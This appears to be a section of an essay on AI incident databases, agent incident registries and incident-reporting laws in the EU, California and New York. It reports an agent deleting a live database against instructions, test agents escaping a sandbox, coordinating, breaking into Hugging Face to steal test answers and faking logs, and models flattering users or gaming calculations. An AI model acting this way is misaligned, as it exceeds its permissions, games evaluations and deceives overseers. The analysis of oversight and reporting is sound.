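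Press reports can show who gets hurt. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents from this database and a similar one, and found that most harmed people who were not using the system. A company that relies on its users' ratings would not hear from these people. The study is a poorer guide to how severe the harms were, because Li and colleagues assumed the worst when a report didn't say whether anyone had suffered. In one such case, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and Li and colleagues assumed that the decision was wrong.

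Both databases record single events, so they rarely include harms that build up over years, such as a gradual loss of skill. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential failures look like ordinary work. After many satisfactory answers, people may trust a system more than it deserves and stop checking it, which makes its next mistake harder to notice. The paper is a perspective and does not measure how often this happens, but GPT-5.4's calculator hacking was a fault of this kind, and newspapers would not have found it.

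### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects failures involving AI agents. In one failure from July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything.

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including existing databases, security advisories, company disclosures, research papers and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needed a source they could retrieve and an exact quotation supporting it. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check does not show whether two people labeling separately would have agreed.

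| How the event became public | Records | Records with harm to a real party |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that its finder or the vendor disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a well-known set of tests for agents. InjecAgent combines 17 tools a user might ask an agent to use with 62 attacker goals, giving 1,054 cases. In every case, the attacker has hidden an instruction in what the tool returns, such as the text of an email. An agent could therefore pass all 1,054 and still delete a database when no attacker is involved, as Replit's did. The cases also cover only three of the registry's 12 kinds of system.

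InjecAgent's designers set out to test attacks, so the gap is a problem only if a company treats a good score as evidence that its agent is safe in general. The gap is also closer to 48 failures than 92, because by the registry's breakdown the other 44 involve systems without generative AI, mostly physical machines, which a test for language models would not cover. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, so they have an interest in finding gaps in existing tests, but anyone can read InjecAgent's cases and confirm that they all involve attackers.

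### Counts without a denominator

Someone suffered real harm in 184 of the registry's 487 records, or 38%. This percentage mostly reflects who publishes what, so it is not a good estimate of the chance that an agent's failure hurts somebody. Disclosed weaknesses and research demonstrations make up 285 of the records but only five of the harms. If researchers had published twice as many of them, with the same share of harms, the registry would contain 189 harms in 772 records, or 24%, even if agents were no safer.

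A single prolific publisher can noticeably skew a collection's figures. Among records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, 24% involved real harm. Excluding the website that supplied the most records raises that share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

To calculate how often agents fail, researchers would need to know how many tasks agents carried out in total. The 92 failures would be about one in 109,000 if agents had carried out 10 million tasks, and about one in 109 million if they had carried out 10 billion. The 92 also include only failures that somebody disclosed and Kumar and colleagues found. If only one in a hundred failures met both conditions, the true rate would be a hundred times higher.

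The same problem makes it unfair to rank companies by their number of incidents. A company with 10 incidents in 20 million conversations has a third as many incidents as one with 30 in 300 million, but five times as many per conversation. A company that looks hard for its own faults and publishes them will also appear worse than one that does neither.

Comparisons within the registry can mislead too. Among the generative AI agents, 54% of the records of fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% for assistants that act only when someone asks. This difference is weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because most of the assistants' records came from researchers and vendors, who rarely harm anyone when they demonstrate a weakness. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole registry for how events became public, the shares were 45% and 42%. Autonomy may still be dangerous,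 but these records are not enough to tell.

Companies know how many conversations and tasks their models handle, so they have the missing denominators for calculating incident rates. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, given as cases per 100,000 replies, show that a company can publish rates without releasing private conversations.

### What the law requires

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions and deadlines in the main reporting laws. New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

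| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful general models | Large developers of frontier models |
| What | "Serious incidents" | "Critical safety incidents" | The same as California |
| To whom | The national authority that supervises the product | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
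| How fast | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| What the public and rivals see | No automatic publication; confidentiality rules apply | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 | Yearly reports from the new office |

In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, so Article 73 may affect companies later than lawmakers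 planned.

California's definition is narrower. It covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
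4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

These laws would almost certainly not require companies to report Tay's abuse, Bing Chat's insults or GPT-4o's flattery. They therefore add little to what the public and rival companies can learn from most failed releases, and both groups still depend on what the maker decides to publish.

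Rivals might learn very little even from a reportable incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that the American state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. The EU's template covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the full explanation for a final report, but rivals have no right to read either report. By contrast, De Havilland's competitors could read how the Comet had failed because a public inquiry published its findings.

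Some researchers at Georgetown University want companies to report every incident and near miss, because harms that look minor one at a time may add up. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies and officials would then have many more reports to process, especially if someone has to read each one. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents, so a duty that covers only what a company's own software detects would miss many failures. California partly allows for this by also letting members of the public send reports to the Office of Emergency Services.

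### An attack that no law covered

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of California's law. OpenAI had put agents in a closed computing environment to measure their hacking skills. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave notes for each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. The incident was not a failed release, because OpenAI was still testing one of the two models involved and had turned off some of the other's usual safeguards.

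A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the fourth category could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena had written that it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, but they mainly doubted that the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In late August, outside investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This makes it much easier to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI, but a developer would still have to decide whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

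A company therefore has to answer the hardest questions about an incident before it knows whether it must report it. Arnold and Llerena object that the purpose of a report is to supply that information. They would base the duty to report on how much an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, and would apply it even to models that a company uses only internally. Since the reports are short, the state could ask for them often and save detailed inquiries for the worst cases. Their test seems better, but a company and the state might disagree about what counts as surprising, so the rules would have to be clear.

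OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack voluntarily and later asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) presents recommendations, not yet law, that include wider incident reporting and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

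### Separating reports from punishment

Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA without much fear of punishment. People who want a similar arrangement for AI argue that companies will hide their failures if every report could lead to a lawsuit. Arnold and Llerena suggest a limited version in which companies combine their reports and remove names so that officials learn about problems "without punishing anyone for proactively uncovering issues". They warn that as long as reporting remains mostly voluntary, the companies that report will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

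OpenAI's experience seems to support them. Two weeks after OpenAI explained its part in the attack, a group of state attorneys general demanded its records of any earlier break-ins by its models, in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). California sued in November, alleging that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). Other companies may conclude that disclosing nothing is safer. But Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days before OpenAI explained it, so OpenAI might not have been able to stay silent for long.

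The main objection is that protection could let a company escape responsibility for its own decisions. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) complain in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that describing the attack as the work of "rogue" agents draws attention away from how managers set up the test. If the state promised not to punish whatever a company reported, a careless company could report every incident without changing its practices.

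Aviation's rules answer part of this objection, because they do not protect crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. An AI law could likewise protect reports of near misses while leaving companies fully liable when somebody gets hurt. A company could safely report that its monitoring had failed overnight without causing harm, but if its agents had broken into another firm that night, that firm could still sue. The comparison with aviation is weaker in another respect, because NASA's system protects individual pilots and mechanics, who fear for their licences, whereas the AI laws put the duty on companies, which can treat a fine as a business cost.

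Employees also need protection, since they may know about a failure that their company has decided not to report. SB 53 forbids retaliation against some of them, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a problem may have to rely on more general employment law.

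### Do known failures come back less often?

Incident databases would be most clearly worthwhile if failures became rarer after people recorded them. Neither Richards and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues measured this, and their data are poorly suited to measuring it. The AI Incident Database includes several crashes of Teslas into emergency vehicles, and one of its news reports describes a crash as the third time a car on Autopilot had hit a parked one. Publicity had evidently not ended these crashes, but nobody can tell from the database whether they had become rarer without knowing the number of miles driven.

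A database's counting method can also hide repetition. The Agent Incident Registry gives a campaign of attacks a single record, however many victims it had. Sidhu and colleagues say that whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or several is an unsolved problem.

Researchers could get a better answer by testing models directly, because they would then know how many questions each model was asked as well as how many it failed. They could choose 50 faults with known publication dates, write a thousand new questions for each, and test models released before and after those dates. The questions would have to be new because a developer may have trained its model on the published examples. Newer models also tend to be better in general, so the researchers would need to test for similar faults that nobody had publicised and see whether the publicised ones had declined more. They could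 also compare companies. If the publicised faults became much rarer in the models of the company that had the original failure but not in its rivals' models, the lesson probably did not spread between companies.
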